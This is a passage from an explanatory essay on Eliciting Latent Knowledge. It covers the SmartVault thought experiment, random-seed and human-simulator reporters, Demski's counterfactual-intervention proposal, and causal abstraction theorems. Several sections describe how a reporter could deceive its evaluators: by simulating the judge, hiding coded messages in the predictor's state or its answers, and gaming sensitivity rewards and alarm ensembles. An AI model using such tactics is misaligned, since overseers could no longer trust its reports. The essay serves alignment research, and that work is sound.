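Another idea was to fix a small set of variables for each question in advance. That could leave an honest reporter with nothing to read, because a predictor might store its knowledge as a list of claims in whatever order it encountered them. A third idea was to show each reporter a random subset of the activations, hoping that some subsets would allow translation but not simulation. But if simulation needs far fewer variables than translation, almost every subset big enough for translation will also allow simulation.

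### Holding the footage fixed

A stronger test compares two states, z and z′, that look the same to a person because the predicted footage is identical. The diamond is safe in z, but in z′ someone has hacked the camera and stolen the diamond. The test requires R(z, q) and R(z′, q) to differ when q is the question of whether the diamond is safe.

A plain human simulator cannot pass the test, however clever the simulated human is. Its answer depends only on the footage and the actions, which are the same in both states, so the answer is the same too. A reporter that takes the competent robber's shortcut also fails, because people will believe the diamond is safe in both cases.

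The pairs are hard to find. Setting a single used variable by hand won't usually produce one, because a used variable is by definition one that can change the predictor's output. The experimenter needs changes that cancel out in the footage, such as adding a theft and a screen to hide it. The experimenter could instead leave a screen in place and change only the theft, but the predictor may never have computed what happens behind the screen. The footage also has to match very closely, because a simulator could give different answers if the hacked version has even a faint flicker.

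Pairs would be easier to get if the predictor were a variational autoencoder, as Christiano and colleagues describe it in an appendix. Such a model summarises each scene in a list of numbers, z, and generates footage from it. During training, one part of the model takes the initial footage, the actions and the later footage, and draws a random z that could account for them. Drawing twice for the same recording gives two states consistent with the same visible evidence.

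But most such pairs will not be useful. Suppose the model gives theft a probability of 1% on a certain recording. The chance that exactly one of the two draws contains a theft is 2 × 0.01 × 0.99, or about 2%. A rule requiring different answers on every pair would penalise the direct translator on the other 98%. To keep only the pairs that differ on theft, the experimenter would have to know which states contain one, which is what the reporter was meant to determine.

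Rewarding variation in general is easier because nobody has to identify the mixed pairs. The Alignment Research Center describes proposals to do this by rewarding reporters whose answers are hard to predict, or whose answers are sensitive to changes in the predictor's state.

### The random-seed reporter

The counterexample to these proposals is a human simulator that reproduces a person's uncertainty. After watching the footage, a person might think there is a 10% chance that someone has stolen the diamond. The plain simulator would answer "safe", the more likely option. The random-seed reporter instead samples its answer from the person's posterior distribution (their probabilities after seeing the evidence), using the predictor's state as the source of randomness.

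One way to do this is with a hash, a function that scrambles its input into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same input. Suppose the hash of the state is a number between 0 and 1, and the reporter answers "stolen" when it falls below 0.1. On a pair with one safe state and one stolen state, the two hashes behave like independent draws:

| Answer on the safe state | Answer on the stolen state | Random-seed reporter | Direct translator |
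|---|---|---|---|
| safe | stolen | 0.9 × 0.1 = 9% | 100% |
| stolen | safe | 0.1 × 0.9 = 9% | 0% |
| safe | safe | 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% | 0% |
| stolen | stolen | 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% | 0% |

The random-seed reporter's answers differ on 18% of pairs, even though the footage in each pair is identical. These differences are split evenly between the right and wrong directions, so the reporter is no more likely to answer "stolen" when there has been a theft. Its answers therefore depend on the predictor's state without tracking whether a theft occurred.

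This reporter also performs perfectly in training. On scenes where people are certain, the probability of theft is either 0, so the hash is never below it, or 1, so the hash always is. Either way, the reporter's answer matches the human label. Using the state as a random seed adds little complexity or computation to the plain simulator, and the Alignment Research Center points out that wherever simulating a human is much simpler and faster than translating, simulating one with this seed is too.

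A general reward for variation can even be higher for the random-seed reporter than for the translator. If only 1% of the states drawn for a recording contain a theft, the translator's answers differ on 2% of random pairs. The random-seed reporter's answers still differ on 18%, so it would receive about nine times the reward, even though its answers carry no information about the theft.

The same reward would undermine a practical safeguard that Christiano and colleagues suggest, which is to train many different reporters and treat an action as unsafe if any of them reports tampering. They warn that this stops working once training optimises reporters for alarming answers or for diversity itself. With ten random-seed reporters that each use a different hash, at least one would raise an alarm on about 65% (1 − 0.9<sup>10</sup>) of safe scenes that look like this one, and on the same share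 of the thefts.

### Making the reporter less random

The crude version is easy to detect by testing some irrelevant variables. Its hash covers the whole state, so its answer is as likely to change when an experimenter alters a variable for the time of day as when the experimenter alters one for the theft. A translator's answer would change only in the second case. A more careful reporter could hash only the variables that describe the tampering. Its answers would then not depend on the time of day, but they would still be wrong as often as right whenever they differed. Locating those variables takes some knowledge of the predictor, so testing irrelevant variables does make it harder for a bad reporter to pass.

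Another proposal was to penalise large changes in the answer between nearby states. For example, in a series of thefts, the robber might raise the screen in 1 second, then 0.5, then 0.25, until on the tenth attempt it goes up between two camera frames. The translator gives the same answer about the ninth and tenth attempts, but the plain simulator answers "stolen" nine times and then "safe". The penalty would count against the simulator, and even more against a hash, whose answers change sharply everywhere.

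But states that are close together can describe very different worlds. If the predictor stores its knowledge as sentences, adding the word "not" barely changes the state but greatly changes the world it describes, so the translator's answers must change greatly too.

The most promising repair in the contest was to reward useful answers. One version trains a second model to guess the predictor's activations from the reporter's answers, and rewards the reporter when the guesses are good. The output of a hash is nearly useless to a model with limited computing power, so the simple random-seed reporter scores badly. A reporter can still cheat by hiding messages in its answers, for example in its wording. If the rules allow only short, consistent answers, it can encode information in its answers to questions that people are unsure about, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon. People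 are also unsure whether tampering has taken place, so the reporter might choose that answer to convey other information rather than to report the truth.

The Alignment Research Center doubts that this last kind of cheating is always computationally feasible. It treated the counterexample as a substantial extra assumption and gave prizes to proposals that only this counterexample could defeat. The best proposals to reward sensitivity received only honourable mentions.

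### Labels for cases people cannot judge

Someone has to know which state contains the theft to separate the 9% of pairs where the answers differ in the right direction from the 9% where they differ in the wrong direction. Knowing only that a pair is mixed isn't enough, because a reporter that always answers backwards gives different answers on every mixed pair, just as the translator does.

A small version of this problem has come up in research on language models. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested probes that learn, without labels, a direction in the activations that separates a claim from its denial. Such a probe scores each claim, but nothing in its training determines whether a high score means true or false. The researchers chose whichever reading ranked the claims better, which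 they could do only because they had the correct labels.

For a single direction, one labelled easy case might be enough to show which way round its answers are. A more complicated reporter can answer correctly on easy cases but give reversed or random answers on hard ones. The labels therefore have to cover the hard cases, where people can't tell from the footage what happened. An operator who plans the tampering can label it, but this only provides labels for tampering that a person could devise.

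An experimenter could get further labels by installing hidden sensors, such as extra cameras or microphones whose readings the predictor never has to predict, and showing those readings to the people who label the scenes. The Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* objects that a simulator could predict the extra readings too and answer as a person would after seeing all of them. It can include a predicted reading for every sensor that might exist. Such a simulator would get every label right and still fail when the tampering fools all the sensors.

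Covert tampering might also resemble tampering that people can see. A plan that puts a fake diamond on the camera may be nearly the same as one that puts something impossible there, so people could learn to recognise the first from the second. The counterexample is a plan in which any small change has a completely different effect. For instance, an AI could first commit to its next 50,000 actions, using a device that cuts the power to its motors if it departs from them. Changing action 34,279 might otherwise have made the tampering visible, but now it just shuts the AI down, leaving no visible tampering to learn from.

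Simulated vaults would provide perfect labels, because whoever builds the simulation can look up where the diamond is. The Alignment Research Center thinks it is far too hard to build enough simulations that closely resemble the real world, and a reporter that translates in a simulation may not translate outside it.

Some researchers hope to train a reporter on labels from a series of increasingly careful human judges, H(1) to H(N), and have it extrapolate to the truth. *ELK prize results* argues that the reporter may instead learn H(M) for some M greater than N, a judge that is better than any in training but that some tampering still fools. Telling the reporter which judge produced each label doesn't clearly help, because the simplest way to fit such data may be to model how the labels were produced. Asking it for the labels of a judge who never existed would then give unpredictable results.

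*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) applies a similar idea to language models. It trains a model under oversight of varying quality and, at deployment, conditions it on an "ideal" evaluator, relying on the model's latent knowledge of what such an evaluator would want. The same objection seems to apply, because the training data doesn't show whether the model's idea of an ideal evaluator is someone who knows the truth or just someone harder to fool.

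### Whether easy labels might be enough

Labels for hard cases may be unnecessary. Christiano and colleagues find it plausible at first sight that training on easy scenes alone will produce a translator. The predictor must already understand the scene to predict the footage, so the most natural way to answer questions may be to translate that understanding.

The labels can't guarantee it, because the plain simulator, the reporter with the robber's shortcut and the random-seed reporter all fit them perfectly. The hope depends on which reporter the training process tends to find.

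If training only slightly favours the translator, mistakes in the labels could remove that preference. With a billion labelled scenes and one mistake in every hundred million, there are ten scenes where predicting the human's answer scores better than answering truthfully. Christiano and colleagues think this is manageable, and suggest penalising an answer only when people are confident that some alternative is better, and rechecking any label that has an unusually large influence on the reporter's behaviour in confusing situations. If training would favour the translator with perfect labels, it would also do so with some small error rate.

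Experiments with probes give the hope some support. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports that truthfulness probes generalise reasonably well from limited supervision, and suggests they may be a promising approach to ELK. Canavan and colleagues say the same work shows that probes trained on simple statements carry over to harder multiple-choice questions.

Their own results are more mixed. They trained a probe on easy statements that compare numbers and tested it on harder tasks, using Llama 3.1 models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. One task was to rank safe sequences of computer commands above malicious ones. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking, the probe scored 0.87 with the larger model, so training on number comparisons did carry over to a quite different task. None of the other methods they compared scored above 0.75 when at least 99% of the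 command sequences available for training were safe. With the smaller model, the probe scored only 0.67.

The methods did worse on other tests. In one, the task was to pick the correct solution to a maths problem, and the researchers added a character to the prompt who agreed with a randomly chosen solution. This lowered most methods' accuracy by more than 10 percentage points. Adding stray punctuation to a solution usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and changing its tense by less than 2. In another test, the question in the prompt was whether political statements were factually correct, but the answers from nearly every method, including the probe trained on easy labels, matched the statements' political leaning more closely than their correctness.

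The agreeing character is the closest of these to a human simulator, since the methods tended to track what somebody in the prompt believed. But it is still far from a reporter that models its evaluators, and the models date from 2024, so these failures are weak evidence of how often training would produce such a reporter. The favourable result is also limited. Canavan and colleagues could score the probe on malicious commands only because they already knew which commands were malicious. They warn that where nobody has such labels, a method may fail without anyone noticing until the consequences are catastrophic.

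## Using the reporter to define interventions on the predictor

Labels for hard cases are scarce because someone has to know what happened in a scene that looks innocent. Abram Demski proposed a way around this in which people choose what happened, and a search uses the reporter to change the predictor's state to match their choice. The proposal was the only one of its kind to win a prize in the Alignment Research Center's contest.

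### From an answer back to the state

One round of the proposal goes like this:

1. Run the predictor on a scene to get its state z, and let a person put questions to the reporter.
2. Choose a counterfactual of the form "what if the answer to question Q had been A?" The person can suggest one, or a random draw can supply it.
3. Find the smallest change to z that makes the reporter answer A to Q.
4. Recompute everything downstream of that change in the predictor's computation.
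5. Ask the reporter further questions about the new state, and have the person judge whether the answers are plausible given the counterfactual.

Step 3 is a search for the state z′ that minimises d(z, z′) subject to R(z′, Q) = A, where d could be the number of variables that differ. Training penalises a reporter when its answers in step 5 are inconsistent with each other. Demski adds that the reporter has to answer each question separately, from the predictor's state alone. It isn't told which counterfactual applies or how it answered earlier questions.

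In a causal dependence test, the experimenter alters a chosen variable and checks whether the reporter's answer changes. This procedure starts with an answer and finds the variables it depends on, so the experimenter doesn't have to guess which ones matter. For example, the reporter that infers theft from E (someone has entered) and L (the case is unlocked) wrongly reports theft when a guard opens the case to clean it. A dependence test would reveal this mistake only if the experimenter thought to alter the guard variable.

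Suppose instead that the scene has a guard in the vault and a locked case, and we ask for the counterfactual "someone has stolen the diamond". The smallest change that makes this reporter agree is to unlock the case. The predictor then recomputes the footage, which shows a guard beside an open case with the diamond still in it. If the reporter reads the answer to "Is the case empty?" from the predictor, it will answer no. The person can see that a stolen diamond shouldn't still be in its case, without having thought about guards.

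The person also has an advantage over a simulator that works from the video, because they chose the counterfactual and so know the diamond is gone. An operator who plans a theft has the same advantage, but only for thefts that people can plan. Here the person can name an outcome without saying how anyone would bring it about.

### A theft that leaves the video unchanged

Suppose nobody enters the SmartVault and the predicted video shows the diamond on its pedestal. The person asks for a counterfactual in which someone has stolen the diamond but the predicted video is exactly the same.

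Without the condition on the video, a plain human simulator could pass the test. The smallest change to the predictor that makes the simulator answer "stolen" might erase the diamond from the predicted video. The simulator would then answer every further question as a person looking at an empty pedestal would, and those answers are consistent with a theft.

If the video is held fixed and the reporter is a direct translator, the search has to move the diamond in the predictor's model and also add whatever keeps the footage normal, such as a screen in front of the lens. The person finds nothing wrong when the translator then answers that the diamond is gone, that the camera isn't showing the room, and that somebody has been inside.

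The search fails for the plain simulator because only the footage and the actions affect its answer. If the experimenter makes the change some other way, the simulator answers "safe" even though the person knows the diamond is gone.

This is a way to make the pairs of states that were hard to find before, with identical footage but different facts, and each pair comes with a label. The earlier questions in step 1 also help by exposing the random-seed reporter. A new seed picks out a different world, so answers unrelated to the theft change along with the answer about the theft.

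### Matching the consequences of changes

Demski worked out the reasons for the proposal in a longer post, *ELK Thought Dump* (2022), which treats ELK as a problem about meaning. Translating the predictor's state requires an account of what makes a variable in it represent the diamond rather than something else.

This proposal is based on counterfactual correspondence. A model and a part of the world correspond under some mapping if every intervention on one has matching consequences in the other. For example, changing the air pressure at one point in a computer model of a hurricane should have effects that resemble those of the same change in the real storm. A reporter also proposes a mapping, from the predictor's state to human concepts, so one can penalise the reporter when changes on the two sides don't match.

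The comparison relies on people's beliefs about causes, which may be less accurate than the predictor's model. Demski suggests averaging the penalty over the causal models that people consider possible, weighted by the probability they give each one. Suppose people give 70% probability to the view that an alarm scares thieves away and 30% to the view that it makes no difference. If each mismatch adds a penalty of 1, a reporter whose answers follow the first view gets an average penalty of 0.3, and one whose answers follow the second gets 0.7.

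Demski argues that a reporter is probably bad if its account fits only improbable causal models, which seems fair as a rule of thumb. But if the predictor has discovered that alarms make no difference, the honest reporter is the one with the penalty of 0.7. The penalty is least reliable when the predictor has learned something surprising about causes, and such discoveries are part of what ELK is supposed to elicit.

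Changing a variable in the predictor can also have effects that the same change in the world would not. If the predictor simulated events in order, a change to one variable would affect only later events, as in the world. But predictors can also reason backwards from evidence. Demski's example is Markov chain Monte Carlo, a method that starts with a guess about every variable and keeps revising each guess in light of the others. If the predictor infers an intruder from a footprint, deleting the footprint from its state may delete the intruder as well, whereas wiping away a real footprint would not remove the intruder.

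This affects step 4, because what is downstream in the predictor's computation isn't necessarily later in the world. The person may have meant that someone wiped the floor, while the recomputed state describes a day when nobody came. An honest translator would then report that nobody came and score lower for it.

Demski answers that one needs to know how the predictor itself represents the counterfactual, which is different from the effect of changing its internals. But finding this out requires the translation that was missing in the first place. Demski therefore has the reporter learn both to answer questions and to modify the predictor so that it reasons as if the intervention had happened.

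### Knowledge as tracking the truth

The same post proposes a definition of knowledge from the philosopher Robert Nozick. Someone knows a claim p if four conditions hold:

- p is true.
- They believe p.
- If p were false, they would not believe it.
- If p were true, they would believe it.

The last two of Nozick's conditions say that the belief tracks the truth, and their meaning depends on how one reads "would". Nozick seems to have meant it counterfactually. Demski prefers conditional probability, because of a case with dominoes. The predictor sees the first domino in a row tip over and knows that nothing will interfere, so it knows that the last one will fall. If someone reached in and held up the last domino, the predictor, going by the evidence it had, would still expect it to fall. On the counterfactual reading, it therefore fails the third condition and never knew that the domino would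 fall. On the probabilistic reading it did know, because the last domino almost always falls when the predictor has such evidence.

For ELK, this reduces the two tracking conditions to a correlation between a fact and the reporter's statement of it. Demski thinks a high enough correlation is necessary and sufficient for trusting a reporter, but warns that a high correlation in training may not last once the system is in use.

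The counterfactual reading leads to proposals like the prize-winning one. The probabilistic reading leads to a different reporter, which answers a question X with

P<sub>H</sub>(X | z),

the probability that ideal human reasoning would give X after seeing everything in the predictor's computation. A human simulator computes P<sub>H</sub>(X | footage, actions) instead. Both imitate a human, but they give the human different evidence.

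Demski admits that this is a bit absurd as a plan, because it tells people to look inside the predictor and work out what it knows. It is still useful as a target, because if people would come to prefer another reporter after thinking for long enough, their answers would already take that reporter's advice into account. They could have no good reason to trust a reporter they would never come to prefer, however well it did.

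The two readings can give different results for an actual reporter. Suppose a reporter detects theft from the weight of the robber's pack and is right in every scene that occurs. If an experimenter moves the diamond in the predictor's model but leaves the pack unchanged, the reporter gives the wrong answer. Failing this intervention is weaker evidence against a reporter than it looks, because a reporter can fail even though its answers track theft well.

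### When there is nowhere clean to cut

One of the Alignment Research Center's two objections to the proposal is that the change may be impossible to make properly. It is much easier to make if the reporter is local, meaning that its answer to each question depends on a fixed set of the predictor's variables. The experimenter can then change those variables and recompute the rest.

The Center doubts that honest reporters are local in general, again because the predictor might store its knowledge as a list of claims. The claim about the diamond could be in slot 17 today and slot 402 tomorrow. The predictor may also have derived other claims from it, for example that the weight sensor under the pedestal has a load on it. The smallest change adds the word "not" to the diamond claim and leaves the others alone. Unless the predictor revises them when it recomputes, an honest reporter will say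 that the diamond is missing and that the sensor still has a load on it, and the person will mark the answers as implausible.

The objection is that good reporters may fail the test for reasons unrelated to honesty. It also leaves the experimenter without a clear definition of the intervention, which can help a bad reporter pass.

### Fake interventions

The other objection does describe such a reporter, which uses some fixed part of the predictor's state as a signal. When the signal looks normal, the reporter simulates a human watching the footage. When the signal looks altered, the reporter treats the alteration as a coded description of a counterfactual and simulates a human who watches the same footage but answers questions about that counterfactual.

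Suppose the person asks again for a theft with an unchanged video. The search alters the signal so that it encodes "the diamond is gone and the footage is the same". The reporter decodes this and answers as a person told of the theft would. The judge has been told of the theft, so these are the answers the judge expects. The search has put information that only the judge was supposed to have into the predictor's state.

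In the predictor's model of the vault, nothing has changed and the diamond is still on its pedestal. If a real robber later puts up a screen and takes the diamond, no one will have touched the signal, so the reporter will simulate an ordinary viewer and answer "safe".

The rule that the change should be as small as possible makes this worse. Suppose there are 1,000 yes-or-no questions, so 2,000 counterfactuals of the form "the answer to Q is A", and a group of 11 on-or-off variables that are always zero on ordinary inputs. These variables have 2<sup>11</sup> = 2,048 possible patterns. One pattern can mean "no counterfactual", which leaves 2,047, more than enough to give each counterfactual its own pattern. One more variable can record whether the video must stay the same. Each counterfactual then takes at most 12 changes.

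A believable theft requires changing far more variables, because the search has to move the diamond, put a robber in the room, and place a screen so that every frame stays the same. If that means altering 5,000 variables, the rule selects the fake, which alters less than 1/400 as many. Nobody has to design the code, because training rewards any reporter whose answers are consistent with each other after the smallest change, and this reporter's answers always are.

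Variables that aren't idle can also reveal an intervention. In the earlier example with E, L and T, four of the eight combinations never occur on ordinary inputs. Wherever a predictor has redundancy like this, a value that breaks the usual pattern shows that someone has intervened. Even a genuine intervention can leave such traces, so it is hard to keep a reporter from detecting a counterfactual.

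### Attempts to block the message

*ELK Thought Dump* already contains this counterexample and a hint for a repair. The bad reporter reads its instructions from the same place whatever the question, whereas a translator would read from different places for different questions. One could penalise reporters that always read from the same place. But the instructions can move around or be spread throughout the state as small changes, so the penalty catches only a simple version of the bad reporter.

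Noise could overwrite the message. After the search makes its change, the experimenter adds small random disturbances to the state and checks whether the answers survive. Suppose the noise flips each variable with 10% probability. An 11-variable message then arrives intact 31% of the time. If the message stores each bit five times and the reporter takes a majority vote, it arrives intact about 91% of the time but uses 55 variables. The noise may even hurt the translator more, because it can alter real facts in the predictor's model. The translator should then report the altered facts, while the simulator could read the original ones from a message.

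Combining noise with a penalty for every altered variable raises the total penalty for a robust message, but it is still much lower than the penalty for a theft that takes 5,000 changes.

A more interesting idea is to train several reporters and have them check each other. One reporter is used to search for the change, and another answers the questions. If the second can't read the first one's code, a fake intervention fails, and both reporters are penalized because nobody knows which was at fault. Suppose a share p of the reporters are translators, pairs form at random, and a pair passes only if both members are translators. A simulator then always fails, while a translator fails with probability 1 − p. If half the reporters are translators, a translator fails 50% of the time. If one in a hundred is, a translator fails 99% of the time, almost as often as a simulator. If there are no translators,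 every reporter always fails, so the penalty doesn't favor any of them.

The Alignment Research Center similarly argues that training many reporters and requiring them to agree helps only if some of them are already translators. Reporters with similar training may also converge on the same code or learn to read each other's codes.

Compression might remove the message. A separate model would compress the predictor's state into a short summary that still lets the reporter answer questions, and it seems likely to discard a note about a counterfactual. The Center had considered compression as a separate proposal, and worried that the shortest summary might come from simulating a human. The compressor could estimate how likely a person would think each set of answers was, given the footage, and choose the shortest code for that distribution. In such a code, something with probability p takes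 −log<sub>2</sub> p bits, so "safe" at 99% takes about 0.01 bits and "stolen" at 1% takes about 6.6. The code would reproduce the simulated person's mistakes and discard everything that had no human meaning.

It isn't clear that any model could compute this code, and the Center accepts that compression makes a bad reporter's job harder. But training the compressor together with the reporters favours messages that survive compression, perhaps because they are part of changes that also affect the prediction.

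The search could also change only the predictor's inputs. Every state it reached would then be one that some input produces, which removes the most obvious sign that the state was edited. But a few odd pixels can also carry a message, and the changes may have to be larger. To produce a theft that leaves the video unchanged, the search would also need an input that really leads the predictor to expect one, so it would have to find a way of tampering with the vault.

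None of these repairs rules out the fake in the worst-case setting. In practice, I expect much to depend on whether training uses the test, because that creates the pressure to develop a code. A developer could instead hold the test back and use it once, to audit a finished reporter. A simulator that had never trained on counterfactuals would probably fail, because nothing in its training would have pushed it to learn to decode them. Even then, an honest reporter might fail because the intervention went wrong, and a developer who keeps discarding reporters until one passes is using the audit as training.

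### ELK inside a known causal model

Much of the difficulty so far comes from not knowing how the predictor's variables relate to the world. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) examines what problems remain without that difficulty. It describes the system's environment with a causal influence diagram, a graph of causes and effects that marks some variables as decisions and others as utilities, the quantities that training rewards. An arrow from a variable into a decision means that the system has the variable's value when it decides.

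The main example is a weather reporter that receives a question along with measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind, and gives an answer. Sunshine, Y, affects the measurements, but nobody measures it. The developers see the same measurements as the reporter, so their feedback can't depend directly on Y, and the graph has no arrow from Y to the utility.

The definitions build on this picture:

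- A variable is *observable* for a decision if it has an arrow into that decision, and *latent* otherwise. In ELK, what matters is what is latent for the people asking the questions.
- An *agent* is a map from each possible change in the environment's probabilities to a policy, a rule for choosing answers. It is *robustly capable* if the policy is the best one every time. For example, if the wind gauge jams and the agent's reward depends on the real wind, it stops repeating the gauge's reading and infers the wind from other evidence.
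- An answer is *truthful* if it gives the variable's real value.
- An answer is *honest* if it gives the value that is most probable according to the agent's own causal model and the information it has.
- A *training strategy* consists of a reward that depends only on what the developers observe, a way of collecting data, and an algorithm that turns one agent into another.

A solution to ELK is a strategy that produces a robustly capable, honest agent. Honesty here only requires the agent to report its best guess, without its degree of confidence, so a vault reporter that assigns theft a 40% probability is honest when it answers "safe". The people guarding the diamond would probably want to know that probability too.

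Friedl and colleagues assume that the agent's model contains the same variables as the real environment, and that the agent isn't mistaken about what it observes. The first assumption removes the translation problem, since the agent already has a variable for sunshine and everyone agrees on its name. Some of the results also require that the best policy differs between some environments, and that the agent's answer doesn't affect anything else that matters to its reward. The last requirement is a better fit for a system that only answers questions than for one whose answers decide which plan people carry out.

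Their first result is encouraging. If the agent's information is enough to settle Y, its honest answers are exactly the truthful ones above some level of capability. The proof builds on earlier work by two of them, Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt, which showed that agents that do well under enough changes to their environment must have learned its causal structure. Let δ be the agent's regret, the reward it loses compared with the best policy. The errors in its probabilities are at most some constant times δ. If the constant were 20, any regret below 0.025 would keep the errors below one half, so the agent would give the true value more than half the probability and choose it as its best guess.

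The other results concern an evaluator that rewards answers matching its own best guess. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the agent can learn to predict, every robustly capable agent simulates the evaluator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, a strategy that is indifferent between robustly capable agents may produce either an honest agent or one that simulates the evaluator.

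Suppose a weather reporter's evaluator thinks that dry days are sunny and wet days aren't, which is true at all the training sites. Later the reporter answers questions about a valley where cold, dry days are foggy. On those days, an honest reporter says that it isn't sunny, and a simulator of the evaluator says that it is. Both earned full reward in training, and both may have a perfect causal model of the valley, but the honest reporter uses it to describe the weather, while the simulator uses it to predict what the evaluator would say. On a dry day at a training site, a causal dependence test that set the rainfall variable to wet would change both answers. On a dry, foggy day in the valley, it would change only the simulator's answer, because the honest reporter already says that it isn't sunny.

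The proof shows that rewarding the truth and rewarding agreement with the evaluator favour the same policies throughout training, so the strategy might produce an agent that pursues agreement everywhere. This argument depends mostly on the strategy being "indifferent", and a strategy that prefers simpler agents isn't. With shared variables, that preference might favour honesty, because the simulator has to model the evaluator as well as the weather. The counterexample to penalising complicated reporters needed a predictor whose concepts were hard to translate, which the shared variables rule out.

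The theorem also covers only strategies that depend on the agent's behaviour. The training data record the developers' observations and the reward, but nothing about the agent's internals. Demski's procedure edits the predictor's internals and scores what follows, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. Friedl and colleagues suggest feedback from interpretability methods as future work. Their interventions change the environment, such as the climate or a wind gauge, whereas a causal dependence test changes the predictor's state.

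Knowing the environment's causal structure would still help the judge in Demski's procedure. The judge would know which answers a given change should affect, so wouldn't need to average over theories about alarms, and could catch more reporters whose answers don't fit together. The judge still wouldn't catch the reporter that reads coded messages, because that reporter would simulate a judge who knows the same structure. A causal map of the predictor would be more useful, because an experimenter could use it to move the diamond and put up the screen by hand, without a search that a fake could exploit. But anyone who had such a map would already have most of a direct translator.

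## Flexible mappings that pass interchange tests on untrained networks

Researchers try to build causal maps of real networks, mostly using a theory called causal abstraction. An experimenter writes down an algorithm that might explain how a network does a task, looks for the parts of the network that play the roles of the algorithm's variables, and checks that changing a variable has the same effect as changing the corresponding part. For ELK, this could show whether the predictor has a variable for theft at all. But the result depends heavily on how complicated a map the experimenter allows.

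### Matching a network to an algorithm

An introduction from the Stanford AI Lab uses a network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that the network adds the first two to get S, keeps the third as W, and then adds S and W. On the input 1, 3, 5, this algorithm computes S = 4 and outputs 9. On 4, 5, 6, it computes S = 9 and outputs 15. Running the algorithm on 1, 3, 5 but replacing S with the 9 from the other run gives 9 + 5 = 14. If some part of the network plays the role of S, copying that part's activations from the second run into the first should also make the network output 14.

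Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps after which the network's output matches the algorithm's. A network can get every ordinary sum right and still score badly, because it may add the numbers differently from the algorithm.

Often no single neuron plays the role of S. Suppose the network has two hidden units, h<sub>1</sub> = 2S − W and h<sub>2</sub> = 2W − S, and outputs their sum. They hold 3 and 6 on the first input, and 12 and 3 on the second. Swapping only h<sub>1</sub> gives 12 + 6 = 18, and swapping only h<sub>2</sub> gives 3 + 3 = 6. But S and W can be recovered from the two units together:

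S = (2h<sub>1</sub> + h<sub>2</sub>) / 3 and W = (h<sub>1</sub> + 2h<sub>2</sub>) / 3.

If the experimenter converts the units to S and W, replaces S with 9 and converts back, the units then hold 13 and 1, and the network outputs 14.

This conversion is called an alignment map, φ. It has to be invertible because, after the swap, the experimenter must convert the result back into the network's activations to run the rest of the computation. In distributed alignment search, experimenters use gradient descent to learn a φ whose swaps make the network's output match the algorithm's. The φ in this example is linear, and most research considers only linear maps, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require linearity.

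### A map that does the network's work

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) uses a small circuit to show what can go wrong with other maps. The task is to check that two pairs of objects either both match or both differ. The proposed algorithm computes whether the first pair matches (B<sub>1</sub>) and whether the second pair matches (B<sub>2</sub>), then compares the two results. The circuit instead has a bit D<sub>1</sub> for whether the first pair matches and a bit D<sub>2</sub> that already holds the final answer, which the output copies.

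Suppose the first pair matches and the second doesn't, so D<sub>1</sub> = 1 and D<sub>2</sub> = 0. According to the algorithm, setting B<sub>1</sub> to 0 should change the answer to yes, because neither pair would then count as matching. Setting D<sub>1</sub> alone to 0 doesn't change the output, which doesn't depend on D<sub>1</sub>. But a map can define B<sub>2</sub> as "D<sub>1</sub> and D<sub>2</sub> are equal", which gives the right value on every ordinary input. Under this map, setting B<sub>1</sub> to 0 while keeping B<sub>2</sub> at 0 means setting D<sub>1</sub> to 0 and D<sub>2</sub> to 1, which changes the output to yes, as the algorithm predicts.

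The circuit passes every swap of this kind, although it never computes B<sub>2</sub> separately. The map computes the new answer and writes it where the output copies it.

### The theorem

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that such maps exist very generally. Given a network and any algorithm for the task it performs, some alignment map gives perfect interchange-intervention accuracy, as long as five assumptions hold:

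- The possible inputs are countable, so one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. This is true of text and digital images.
- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer, so the network never loses information about its input.
- At every layer, and for every possible output, some setting of the activations makes the network give that output.
- The network is big enough to give each of the algorithm's variables its own neuron, in an order that fits the algorithm, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
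- The network gives the right answer on every ordinary input.

The adding network above breaks the second assumption, because the inputs 1, 3, 5 and 2, 2, 5 both give S = 4 and W = 5. An algorithm that starts by adding the second and third numbers gets 8 for the first input and 7 for the second, so no map can match it to the network, whose activations are identical for both. Large networks are less likely to merge inputs like this. Sutter and colleagues prove that, ignoring rounding, a transformer (the kind of network behind current language models) with random weights almost surely keeps all its inputs distinct. The third assumption can fail for language models in theory, but Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that it mostly holds in practice.

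The proof builds a map that works like an enormous lookup table. In a larger adding network that keeps all its inputs distinct, the map gives each input a label and writes that label into every coordinate of the new space. For example, the label might be 17 for 1, 3, 5 and 42 for 4, 5, 6. Anyone who knows the label can look up the input and compute S, so the coordinate assigned to S contains S, along with everything else about the input.

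On an ordinary run, all the labels agree. The map returns the network's original activations, and the network gives the right answer by the fifth assumption. After a swap, the coordinate for S has label 42 and the others have label 17. No ordinary input produces this combination, so the proof can choose freely which activations the map returns for it. The labels identify both inputs, which determine what the algorithm would output after the swap, in this case 14. The map therefore returns activations that make the network output 14. The third assumption guarantees that such activations exist. Since small changes to them don't change the output, there are more than enough to assign different activations to every swap, which keeps the map invertible. The proof repeats this construction layer by layer.

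The same network also matches the algorithm that adds the second and third numbers first. Swapping in 5 + 6 = 11 should give 1 + 11 = 12, so the map writes activations for 12 instead. With 1,000 possible inputs, a single variable has 1,000 × 999 = 999,000 mismatched pairs of labels, and the map needs an entry for each.

Calling this a result about any network is a slight exaggeration, because the theorem's fifth assumption excludes networks that can't do the task. The experiments do cover such networks.

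### Experiments on trained and untrained networks

Sutter and colleagues compared three kinds of map. The first uses the neurons as they are and only chooses which ones to swap. The second is linear and rotates or reflects the activations. The third is a reversible neural network, and adding or widening layers makes it more powerful.

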